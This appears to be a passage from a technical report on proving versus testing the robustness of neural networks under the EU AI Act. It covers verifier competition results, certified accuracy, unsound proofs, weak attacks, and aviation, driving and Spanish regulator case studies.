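| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

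Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft networks. When researchers first checked the networks' properties, a single case could take days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN needed a few seconds for most of them.

The results also confirm that parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, including some that let all 150,528 input values change, but it failed on 77 of the 200 transformer cases, even though the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because a transformer multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds fit products less tightly than they fit a ReLU unit. The benchmark also left out the images that a quick method could verify, so the share of proofs on ordinary images would be higher.

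The image transformers were also simpler than those used in products. They had two or three layers, the builders had replaced one type of layer to make verification easier, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The proofs covered changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value, or one step on the usual 256-shade scale. Verifiers can handle larger networks if they aren't transformers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a figure of more than a million neurons for robustness properties.

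In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that sorts these lists into two classes. The results therefore don't show that verifiers can already handle language. The benchmark's builders reworded each sentence in several ways, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model or a rewording that lands outside the box. The 662 refutations are also hard to interpret, because a misclassified point in the box may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

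Work on language models is at a much earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves near given inputs in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It certifies one layer at a time, uses five text samples per test, and takes about a second per sample in the first layer. The certificates cover which positions in a text the layer attends to, and they guarantee nothing about the text that GPT-2 produces. Language models in commercial use can have over a thousand times as many parameters.

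Even with unlimited computing power for the bounds, the number of possible inputs would be a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that it grows exponentially with the length of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads, allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure can be described in symbols, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar. It also argues that limiting how fast a model's outputs can change, which works for some image networks, probably would not suit language models. Such limits apply to distances between lists of numbers, not to differences between texts, and they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to follow exact rules.

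A provider of a chatbot that accepts free text should therefore plan on testing, but a proof is at least worth discussing if the system accepts only a form with fixed fields.

### Choosing a verifier

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared verifiers for local robustness and found that the best one depended on the network, the images and the size of the perturbation. Some tools did not work on some types of network. They therefore assessed how much each tool adds to the others, as well as how many cases it solves alone, because two tools with similar totals can solve quite different cases. In one category of the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many cases that the other did not. They recommended running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one automatically for each case.

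By 2026, α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, vibecheck, came first or second on most benchmarks, often settling the same number of properties. Running several tools still helps on hard cases. On a benchmark of 60 difficult image properties, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and vibecheck 33, but vibecheck found a counterexample for one that α,β-CROWN did not settle.

Many tools are adequate for a small network with few inputs. Nine of them settled all 60 cases for a four-input controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A provider with such a network can choose by other criteria, such as a tool's record of wrong answers, whether it can produce certificates, and its licence. PyRAT, which came third overall, is closed source; NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and several others use the commercial solver Gurobi.

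Whether a verifier can settle a case can depend more on the type of property than on the network. One benchmark tested whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, using a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 cases, NNV settled nine and PyRAT eight. Fewer tools can also handle properties that compare two networks or two runs of one network. Only four tools settled any of the 50 cases in a new benchmark of this kind for the aircraft networks. In another, on monotonicity (the requirement that raising an input never moves the output the wrong way), five tools found violations, and four of them refuted all 50 properties. The rule that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose is also a monotonicity property. A provider who needs it should check it early, because a network can fit the data well without being monotonic.

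A provider would probably get worse results at first than teams get in the competition. Most benchmarks are public and several return every year, so teams can tune their tools to them, though NeuralSAT's developers stress that theirs runs without such tuning. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to indicate what people without specialist knowledge can achieve, and it settled 46% of the cases in the main track.

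If the conformity assessment will rely heavily on a proof, the second tool should work differently from the first. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck share several techniques, so they could make the same mistake. PyRAT uses zonotopes, so it offers a more independent check.

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly, both unchanged and under every permitted change. Usually nobody can compute it exactly, but attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower one.

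Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly. An attack finds small changes that alter the label for 20 of those 90, so the accuracy under attack is 70%. A verifier then proves that the label is stable for 55 of the remaining 70 and runs out of time on the other 15. The certified accuracy is 55%, and the robust accuracy lies between 55% and 70%. A better verifier can narrow this range from either end, by proving more labels stable or by finding counterexamples that the attack missed, while a stronger attack can only lower the upper end.

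Kaulen measured both limits on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for networks trained to make proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The results in the table are those Ladner and colleagues report, except for the upper limit, which is the certified accuracy plus the open cases.

| Network and largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Open cases | Upper limit |
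|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

For changes of up to 2/255, these results don't show which of the two networks is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one has the higher upper limit, which is its accuracy under attack, so a provider who looked at only one of these figures would choose a different network depending on which it was. If the provider had set a threshold of 65% in advance, the proofs alone would be enough for the standard network to pass. The wide one would neither pass nor fail, even though its accuracy under attack is almost ten points above the threshold.

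For the larger changes, the limits are little more than a percentage point apart, so the robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The tradeoff is that both networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images. A provider can often make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but then has to check whether the network still does its job well enough.

Closing the remaining gap takes a lot of computation. Across six networks, including two for TinyImageNet, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 images. Those timeouts alone took the equivalent of about 35 days on one machine.

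An assessor should ask for both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, along with the attack and time limit used to obtain them. If a provider reports only accuracy under attack, it should call the figure an upper limit on robust accuracy. If it reports only certified accuracy, a low figure may reflect a weak verifier rather than a weak network. Both figures also have sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for a test set of 10,000 images.

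### Proofs that turned out to be wrong

Verifiers are difficult to test because nobody knows the correct answer in the hard cases. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by planting known counterexamples in networks, which are trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying almost everything around them correctly and robustly. An ordinary attack tends to miss the planted inputs, so the verifier goes on to attempt a proof. If it then reports a successful proof, it has made a mistake. The original version contained 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, including image transformers.

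The 2026 competition used a newer version with 60 cases, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the competition on it, and NeuralSAT gave eight. Another benchmark consisted of 100 logic puzzles with known solutions, written as networks. CORA got one of them wrong and SuperSimple got 14 wrong, although SuperSimple relies on an established library for its bounds. A tool's developers may therefore have no reason to suspect a fault until somebody tests the tool on cases with known answers. A provider can run a small test of this kind by giving the verifier some properties known to be false and recording the results.

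Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that floating-point rounding errors can lead a verifier to certify an image classifier as robust although a violating image exists. Verifiers now handle their own rounding more carefully, but false proofs are still possible. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where they contain the output the device computes.

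The two can differ because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001. Graphics processors often change the order of a long sum to save time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

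Differences between machines, such as the order and precision of their operations, normally change a network's output very little. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect these differences and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation.

An adversary built these networks, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. For a provider that trained its own network, proving a slightly stricter limit and running the device's software on sample inputs should be enough. The result is more worrying for a provider that buys a network from a supplier, or for an assessor who has reason to distrust the provider. Neither can treat a proof about exact arithmetic as protection against deliberate tampering. They would need to know where the weights came from and use a verifier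 that models the device's arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but make no such claim for the GPUs that make verification fast.

### Attacks that found too little

Weak attacks have misled researchers more often than false proofs have. Papers proposing defences for image classifiers typically reported high accuracy under one or two attacks, and later papers then broke the defences. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several published defences had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and that images violating the robustness property still existed. In 2020 Croce and Hein retested many defences with a fixed set of varied attacks and found that most of the published accuracy figures were too high.

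The sensor network from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Suppose a developer rounds each reading to the nearest 0.05 before it enters the network. A tiny change to a reading now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The attack then misses the failure from almost every starting point. But the failure is no rarer than before. Readings of 0.60 and 0.40, for example, still give a score of 0.80.

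Something similar probably happened with the traffic sign classifiers in 2026. These networks store weights as plus or minus one and pass on only the signs of many intermediate values, which has the same effect on the gradient as rounding. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 cases, vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. Four other tools entered but settled none of the cases. A tester using one of the weaker tools could easily have concluded that the classifiers were robust.

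The tools varied similarly in how many planted counterexamples they found. α,β-CROWN found 45, vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple's standard attack found none, so a provider who relied on it would have missed counterexamples to at least 45 properties.

Both benchmarks are unusually hard to attack, one because its networks are binary and the other by design. On ordinary image classifiers, the standard attack did nearly as well as the best tools, finding all 33 known violations for CIFAR-100 and 35 of 39 for TinyImageNet. A simple attack is therefore a reasonable start for a conventional network, but not for one with rounding, binary weights or a special defence.

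Researchers now commonly use a fixed set of different attacks, which makes results easier to compare, but a defence can still make every attack in the set fail without making the network robust. For its own network, a provider should run at least one attack that does not use gradients, start each attack from many points, and check that each attack succeeds when it is allowed to make very large changes to the input. If an attack fails even then, the attack is at fault, because replacing the input entirely can change any useful network's answer.

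### From benchmarks to products

Competition cases are not a representative sample of those that products encounter, because benchmark builders discard cases that are too easy, keep or remove those with known violations, and adjust the networks so that the tools can read them. One benchmark covers software that looks up records in a database. The real system uses a tree of small networks, in which one network's output determines which network runs next. This structure is inconvenient for verifiers, so the builders trained a single larger network instead. A provider that simplifies its network for the verifier has to ship the simplified version or show that it agrees with the original.

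The perturbations are often very small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases about whether a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. The movements were, for example, a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A rolling robot's camera shakes far more than that. These results show that verifiers can handle camera movement, but a robot maker would need proofs for movements thousands of times larger, where the bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

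Changes in the surroundings can also do more damage than any noise on the pixels. The largest of the traffic sign classifiers, which was trained on German signs, recognised 96% of them. On the types of sign that other countries share with Germany, it recognised 88% in Belgium and 82% in China. Testing on Belgian photographs revealed this drop, which neither a proof of stability around German photographs nor an attack on them would have shown. Some researchers try to cover such variation in proofs by training a second network to generate realistic changes, such as slanted handwriting, and verifying both networks together. Six tools settled all 72 cases in a benchmark of this type, but the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate.

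The aircraft networks, with five inputs and 300 hidden units, are the closest comparison for the insulin device. A verifier would probably prove or disprove most rules about a dosing network of that size within seconds, and the provider can check this with a day's work on an early version. The provider can't learn from competition results how far a real glucose sensor strays from the true value at night, or how often wearers mistype a meal. It has to measure those errors before it can decide how large a perturbation the proofs should cover.

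## Case reports from aviation, driving and a regulator's pilot

Companies must choose the network, the property and the time limit themselves, whereas competition organisers set these for each team. Few companies publish how they chose. Some of the fullest public accounts come from aviation, where manufacturers had to justify their software to regulators long before the AI Act. A research project on driving and a guide from the Spanish regulator provide three more cases.

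### Collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks advise an unmanned aircraft on whether and how to turn when another aircraft is near. Katz and colleagues proved rules about single pieces of advice from the prototypes. Under each rule, the network always gives, or never gives, a certain answer when the distance, angles and speeds lie in a stated range.

Cofer (2023), of the aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace, explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* why aviation engineers want more than tests for neural networks. For ordinary software, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. In a neural network, nearly every test runs all the code, so 100% coverage is too easy to reach. Engineers also trace each piece of ordinary code to a requirement, but no single weight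 in a network corresponds to one. They therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

Cofer thinks this may be possible for networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Such networks often replace a conventional program to save memory or computing time.

For these simple networks, Cofer also considers very dense testing and analysis of how much the output can change between data points. Together, these can amount to a proof. Suppose a network has five inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and the tester tries 100 values of each (0.005, 0.015 and so on). At a million runs a second, the 10 billion combinations take less than three hours. No input is more than 0.005 from a tested value. If the analysis shows that a score never changes by more than 20 times the largest change in any input, the score at any point is within 0.1 of the score at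 the nearest tested point. The property therefore holds everywhere if every tested score clears the limit by more than 0.1. Without that bound on how fast the score changes, the 10 billion runs would show only that the property holds at the tested points.

Proofs about the advice do not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That also depends on how fast the aircraft turns, what the other pilot does and how accurately the sensors measure positions. Engineers have to examine these factors in simulations and flight tests, or write a model of the whole encounter. The prototypes also break some of their rules, as the 2026 competition showed.

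Cofer also reports on a collision avoidance network from Boeing, which Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed with the verifier Marabou. They found that the aircraft always turns away, as it should, when an intruder flies in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found an unintended behaviour: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. If this fault occurs only at the edge of the domain, random tests would almost never find it.

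The verifier found the fault but could not show how to correct it. Cofer lists as an open question how to improve the results of reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error.

In a separate demonstration with Boeing test aircraft, the engineers paired a neural network planner with a backup planner. A monitor predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. One scenario used a deliberately defective network, which tested the monitor rather than the network. A provider that relies on this kind of fail-safe needs its strongest evidence to be about the monitor.

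A provider who cites an aviation report should check its terminology. Cofer uses "stability" for the response to small changes around known data points, and "robustness" for behaviour near the boundary of the domain.

### The ForMuLA project

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in aviation. Its example is a deep neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not immediately affect a flight.

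Collins also entered three versions of the network in the verification competition, with different numbers of filters and input sizes. Kaulen and colleagues list three types of property:

- Robustness: small changes in the readings should change the estimate only slightly.
- Monotonicity: the estimate should move in the right direction when an indicator of wear shifts steadily, by between 5% and 20%. For example, a bearing that vibrates more and more should not get a longer estimated life.
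- If-then rules: if the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range.

These rules are suitable for proof because none of them depends on knowing how long a particular bearing will last. Engineers need data from bearings that wore out to check whether the estimates are accurate. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced the global requirements with local properties around the points of the test dataset. Whether a rule also holds between these points depends on how well they represent the domain. Kirov and colleagues leave evidence for the step from local properties to global requirements, and bounds on its error, to future work. Their conclusion about the global requirement is therefore partly statistical,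 although each local proof is exact.

They checked the properties in two steps, with abstract interpretation to prove them and simulations to search for counterexamples.

According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. EASA did not recommend any particular tool.

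ForMuLA's purpose was to investigate formal methods, so it did not compare them with testing to choose the better one. Cofer says the project's goals included proposing formal methods to EASA as a means of compliance and positioning Collins as a technology leader. This doesn't make the proofs less valid, but it limits what a provider can learn from the project about when to choose a proof.

### EASA's rules in 2026

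In September 2026 EASA's rules on machine learning were still proposals (EASA, 2026). The agency has published its technical guidance as concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA published the proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved at all.

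EASA has already applied the concept papers to the certification of some projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular project where the existing rules are inadequate.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft only through aviation law. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

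Developers still choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. EASA asks applicants similarly open questions, such as how they verified that the model meets its robustness properties and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

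EASA is more specific about AI-based tools. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need qualification, which is how aviation engineers establish that they can rely on a tool. The same reasoning would apply to a provider whose AI agent writes proofs that a trusted program checks.

EASA continued the work in the research project MLEAP, which studied three cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for maintenance, and ACAS Xu. A useful property over the whole input domain is much harder to write for the first two than for ACAS Xu.

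### Regions of a driver's behaviour

A car that drives itself part of the time needs an estimate of how quickly the driver could take over. SafeSCAD, a University of York project on shared control in autonomous driving, studied a network that predicts whether the driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. Grese and Pasareanu explain how to verify such a network in *Verification of the learned model*. They chose formal verification because networks can make unsafe predictions on unexpected or adversarial inputs, and a verifier can guarantee that no input in a given neighbourhood leads to one.

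The researchers wanted to cover larger regions than the small neighbourhoods around individual recordings. They first grouped similar recorded inputs using a version of k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Their version also uses the labels, so that all the points in a group share the same one. A verifier then started from the centre of each group and determined how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. This distance is the region's verified radius.

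Suppose one group consists of 400 recordings labelled "fast", with each input scaled from 0 to 1 and the furthest recording 0.12 from the centre. The verifier finds an input 0.09 from the centre that the network labels "medium", and proves that there is no such input within 0.08. The verified region then has a radius of 0.08, and some of the 400 recordings lie outside it.

Grese and Pasareanu call these "safe regions", meaning that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the region. The answer could still be wrong and the car unsafe. If the recordings came from volunteers in a simulator, who might react faster than tired drivers on a motorway, the network could predict "fast" throughout a region where real drivers are slow, and the region would still count as safe. Only measurements of real drivers can reveal this error.

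The regions may also cover very little of the domain. With ten inputs, a region that extends 0.1 in each direction fills 0.2¹⁰ of the space, or about one ten-millionth. A thousand such regions would fill at most one ten-thousandth. Recordings tend to cluster, so the regions may still contain most of what happens in practice. The provider can check this by counting how many new recordings fall inside the regions, which is a statistical test.

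A provider can also use the regions while the car is driving. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using them as guards that indicate how far a controller can trust a prediction. Outside the regions, the car could assume that the driver will react slowly. The car would then have a rule for the whole domain even though the proof is incomplete, but it would give more unnecessary warnings.

They also describe a weaker property, targeted robustness, which rules out only one particular wrong answer, such as labelling a "fast" input as "slow". For a car that is about to hand over control, labelling a "slow" input as "fast" is probably more dangerous, because the car would leave a slow driver too little time to react. The verifier can check for either mistake, so the provider has to work out which one causes harm before writing the property.

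The verifier can also test one input at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. The provider can train the system on counterexamples from any of these checks, but then has to verify the regions again.

Grese and Pasareanu wrote this account as practical guidance and do not report the number of regions, their size or the share of recordings they contain.

### AESIA's six steps

AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, has published a set of guides based on the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements together with the authorities. The guide on robustness is AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), dated 10 December. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus. It divides the assessment of robustness into six steps:

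1. Set the robustness requirements and the metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments that use statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the results and datasets.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics.
5. Interpret the results together, including how they have changed over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it isn't, return to an earlier step.

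The provider chooses the method in the second step, but AESIA gives no criteria for the choice. Its guide states that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that "to test it requires some form of formal analysis". The Spanish verb *probar* can mean "test" or "prove", and "prove" makes more sense here. The guide also requires providers to verify both local and global robustness, depending on the type of model, its purpose and the risks, but its own two examples do not meet this requirement.

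### The promotion system

AESIA's first example is a system that scores employees for promotion. The provider sets thresholds for reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance, and builds a separate validation dataset for each. The provider decides that it cannot develop a suitable formal method, and combines statistical and empirical methods instead.

The decision may well be right, but AESIA's example does not give an assessor enough information to check it. The explanation refers to a section of the guide about uncertainty, which does not cover whether formal methods suit a given system. The example does not state how large the model is, which property the provider wanted to prove, or whether anyone tried a verifier. Elsewhere, AESIA suggests that tables of mixed data may rule out formal methods, partly because they have so many rows. The number of rows is not an obstacle in itself,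 because a verifier works on the trained weights and the permitted input ranges. Mixed data types can be an obstacle, especially if some fields contain free text.

If the system is a small network with numerical fields, some useful rules might be provable, such as that a better performance rating never lowers an employee's score, other things being equal. An engineer could try this on an early version in a few days at most.

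The provider's tests are not ideal for its properties either. It plans to analyse the results with AUC and lift. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen employee who deserves promotion above one who doesn't, and lift compares the system's choices with random selection. Both measure accuracy, so they help assess stability only if the provider also calculates them on altered data.

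A small error could change who is promoted without changing the AUC. Suppose that two employees deserve promotion and there is only one post. If a typing error in one record makes them swap places, a different person gets the job, but the AUC stays the same because it depends only on how deserving employees rank against undeserving ones. To find such cases, the tester has to count how often a small error changes who is promoted. AESIA also warns that AUC can be unsuitable when one class is much rarer than the other, as successful candidates for promotion usually are.

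Robustness also depends on measures outside the model, since neither a proof nor a test of the model fills in missing records. The risk analysis found that the system might have less information about some employees and rank them too low. The provider therefore has the system list these employees, so that staff can add the missing data, and produce an alternative ranking that uses estimates instead.

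### The false-report detector

The second example is a system that looks for false reports among complaints. AESIA considers it especially serious if the system classifies a true complaint as false, because the complaint may then not get proper attention. One requirement is that small changes in wording should not change the classification.

The provider tests this by selecting equal numbers of true and false reports and changing 5% of the words in each at random. This is a stress test with synthetic perturbations. It can find failures, but the failure rate applies only to this mixture of reports and this way of changing them. Random changes can also alter a report's meaning, for instance by removing the word "not", so a different classification might then be correct.

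The provider then adds a method that AESIA calls formal, incomplete, black-box and deterministic. The provider takes a control group of reports whose classification is known, lists the words related to true and false reports, and counts how often each word occurs in every report. From these counts, it builds a function that gives the exact result for every report in the control group. It then compares the system's predictions with the function's for both the control group and other reports.

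AESIA defines formal methods as proving a mathematical property over a domain, which this comparison does not do. The function is built to return the known classifications for the control group, so for that group the comparison is an ordinary accuracy test. For other reports, it shows only how often two classifiers agree on the examples the provider tried. Both classifiers could be wrong about the same report, and neither the accuracy result nor the agreement result applies to reports that nobody tried.

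The function's perfect score on the control group is not evidence that it classifies other reports correctly. Suppose the control group has 200 reports, the list has 500 words and the function gives each word a weight. The provider then has 500 weights to adjust and only 200 results to match, so it can almost always match them all, even if the classifications are random. The function also ignores word order. "My brother threatened my neighbour" and "my neighbour threatened my brother" have the same word counts, so they must get the same result.

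Labelling AESIA's comparison "incomplete" does not help, because even an incomplete verifier proves some properties, but the comparison cannot prove any. It is a statistical method that can still be useful, because reports on which the two classifiers disagree are good candidates for a person to review.

The provider can prove a small result without a verifier by testing every case. Suppose a report has 100 words and the provider lists ten acceptable substitutes for each. There are 1,000 versions with one changed word and 495,000 with two, and a computer can run them all. If the classification never changes, the provider has proved that it is stable for this report under up to two substitutions from the list. With five changed words, which is AESIA's 5%, there are about 7.5 trillion versions, so the provider has to sample. The proof would cover only one report, but the provider could repeat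 it for every true complaint in the verification set.

### What AESIA asks providers to document

The guide's list of documentation on robustness includes instructions for obtaining and interpreting the metrics, the ranges of input and output data, the minimum acceptable values, and the known conflicts with other aims such as privacy. Providers have to update the documentation after every relevant change to the model. The list does not include the provider's reasons for choosing a method or the alternatives it rejected. AESIA refers to its separate guide on technical documentation for how to organise the material.

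AESIA does ask for reasons in other places. A provider must explain why an update changes the guaranteed level of robustness, and which requirement it preferred when two conflict. It could easily add a similar explanation for its methods.

The guide is less helpful on certification. It lists the Hippocratic License and RAIL, two types of software licence with ethical restrictions, among the mechanisms that can provide "certain guarantees of robustness". A licence limits what people may do with a model but does not affect how the model responds to a changed input, so an assessor should not accept either as evidence of robustness.

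AESIA describes sensitivity as decisive for the safety of an AI-controlled insulin pump, because the dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

### What providers find hard

In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations in the EU with 5 to 4,000 employees, including the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The companies were very uncertain about what evidence would show compliance, particularly for bias testing and robustness. One manufacturer could document its development process clearly but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance were acceptable.

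Kilian and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clear verification protocols for the AI Act, unlike established standards such as ISO 27001 on information security. Companies whose systems combine several components, such as image and language processing, had particular difficulty because the standards might be interpreted differently for each. Some healthcare providers also found it hard to fit the new requirements to the medical device rules they had worked with for years.

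Cost may also influence the choice of method, although the interviews were about standards, not how companies choose between proofs and tests. The providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and founders or managers expected to spend 10–20% of their time on standards. One medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000. A company with fewer than 20 employees is unlikely to hire a verification specialist as well, and may choose the tests its engineers already know. If the network is small, a proof using a free verifier could be cheaper than collecting data, but the company has to know about this option.

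Few of the companies took part in writing standards, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. Committees made up mostly of companies with large models may have little interest in standards that help a small provider prove properties of a small network.

Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has a professional interest in both testing and the burden of regulation. The interviews took place when companies expected the requirements for Annex III systems to apply from August 2026, and the later deadline may have eased some of the pressure. The interviewees were companies that build AI, so the study does not show how notified bodies judge a proof or how often they would ask for more tests.

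### How far the cases generalise

Collins, Boeing and the ACAS Xu researchers each proved something useful about a network, but three successes are weak evidence about other systems. Even in a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% under the sample-size rule, because 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.37. These projects were not a random sample, since the ACAS Xu proofs appeared in a paper that introduced a new verifier, ForMuLA was meant to demonstrate formal methods, and Pasareanu helped develop the region-finding technique that SafeSCAD used.

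The cases also overlap. ACAS Xu appears in the 2017 paper, the competition and MLEAP, and Cofer worked on both the Boeing analysis and the bearing estimator. Five publications about successful proofs may therefore cover only two or three systems. All of these systems have numerical inputs, so they are better guides for an insulin device than for a system that reads photographs or complaints.

AESIA's examples are illustrations, so they show how a regulator thinks about the choice but not whether the chosen methods would have worked. None of the cases comes from a completed conformity assessment under the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

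Companies have little reason to publish failed attempts. A team may run a verifier for a week, get no result and return to testing. It may also shrink the perturbation until the proof succeeds, or replace the network with a smaller, less accurate one that the verifier can handle. In the last two cases, the team would publish a success, and readers would not learn what it gave up. Cofer's report of the Boeing fault is a rare exception, though it concerns a research network rather than a product on sale.

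Failures of testing are also underreported, but for a different reason. If a network passes a weak test, nobody may notice that the test was weak until the network causes harm, and investigators may then blame the user or the sensor. Published cases therefore cannot show whether proofs or tests fail more often. Notified bodies examine many providers' documentation, so they could see more of these failures, but only if the providers include their unsuccessful attempts. Under internal control, no outside body routinely sees these failures.

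## Criteria for choosing, applied to three systems

The AI Act, the ISO/IEC standards and AESIA's guide all leave the choice between proof and testing to the provider. Three groups of researchers have come closer to giving a rule, but none explains how to choose for a particular property.

### Published rules

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024), recommend that industrial companies work in three stages. The company first tries to verify the network formally. If the network is too complex or the data have too many dimensions, the company attacks the network instead. If an attack succeeds, the company strengthens the network, for example by adding noisy copies of the data to its training set.

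The same paper later advises starting with attacks if formal evaluation would take a lot of computing time, since it is too early to verify a network that already fails under attack. Attacking first is better for nearly every network, because an attack on a small network takes seconds and one counterexample makes the proof impossible.

Khedher and colleagues don't define "too complex", say how long a company should try, or explain what it may conclude if the attacks find nothing. Their pipeline covers deliberate manipulation, so a provider worried about a noisy sensor or a new hospital needs other tests. They recommend gradient masking, the kind of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, so a company that adds it and repeats the same attack could approve a network that is no better than before. They left trials on real industrial cases to future work, and found that methods for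 time series, such as a wearer's glucose history, were not yet advanced enough.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that assessing robustness requires first deciding which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which perturbations it has to withstand. The use case, the data and the type of model determine the relevant perturbations, and these determine the tests. The paper compares two image networks of the same general type. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues attribute the different tests to different risks, since somebody could plausibly manipulate files in a digital pathology laboratory,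 whereas the X-ray network is more likely to be used on a new population.

The comparison shows how much tests for similar systems can differ. It is weaker evidence that context determines the right test, because the two research teams had different scientific questions and neither was preparing a conformity assessment. A hospital could reasonably want both kinds of test for both networks.

Tamponi and colleagues also criticise general standards. The European Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that cover all AI systems but are clear enough to apply to specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They propose general standards for principles and terminology, separate standards for each domain with lists of relevant perturbations, and a shared repository where providers describe methods and experiences. The repository could also collect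 the failed attempts that companies rarely publish, but it doesn't exist yet, and a provider preparing for December 2027 can't wait for it. Tamponi and colleagues mention that formal methods rely on restrictive assumptions, but give no rule for when a provider should use one.

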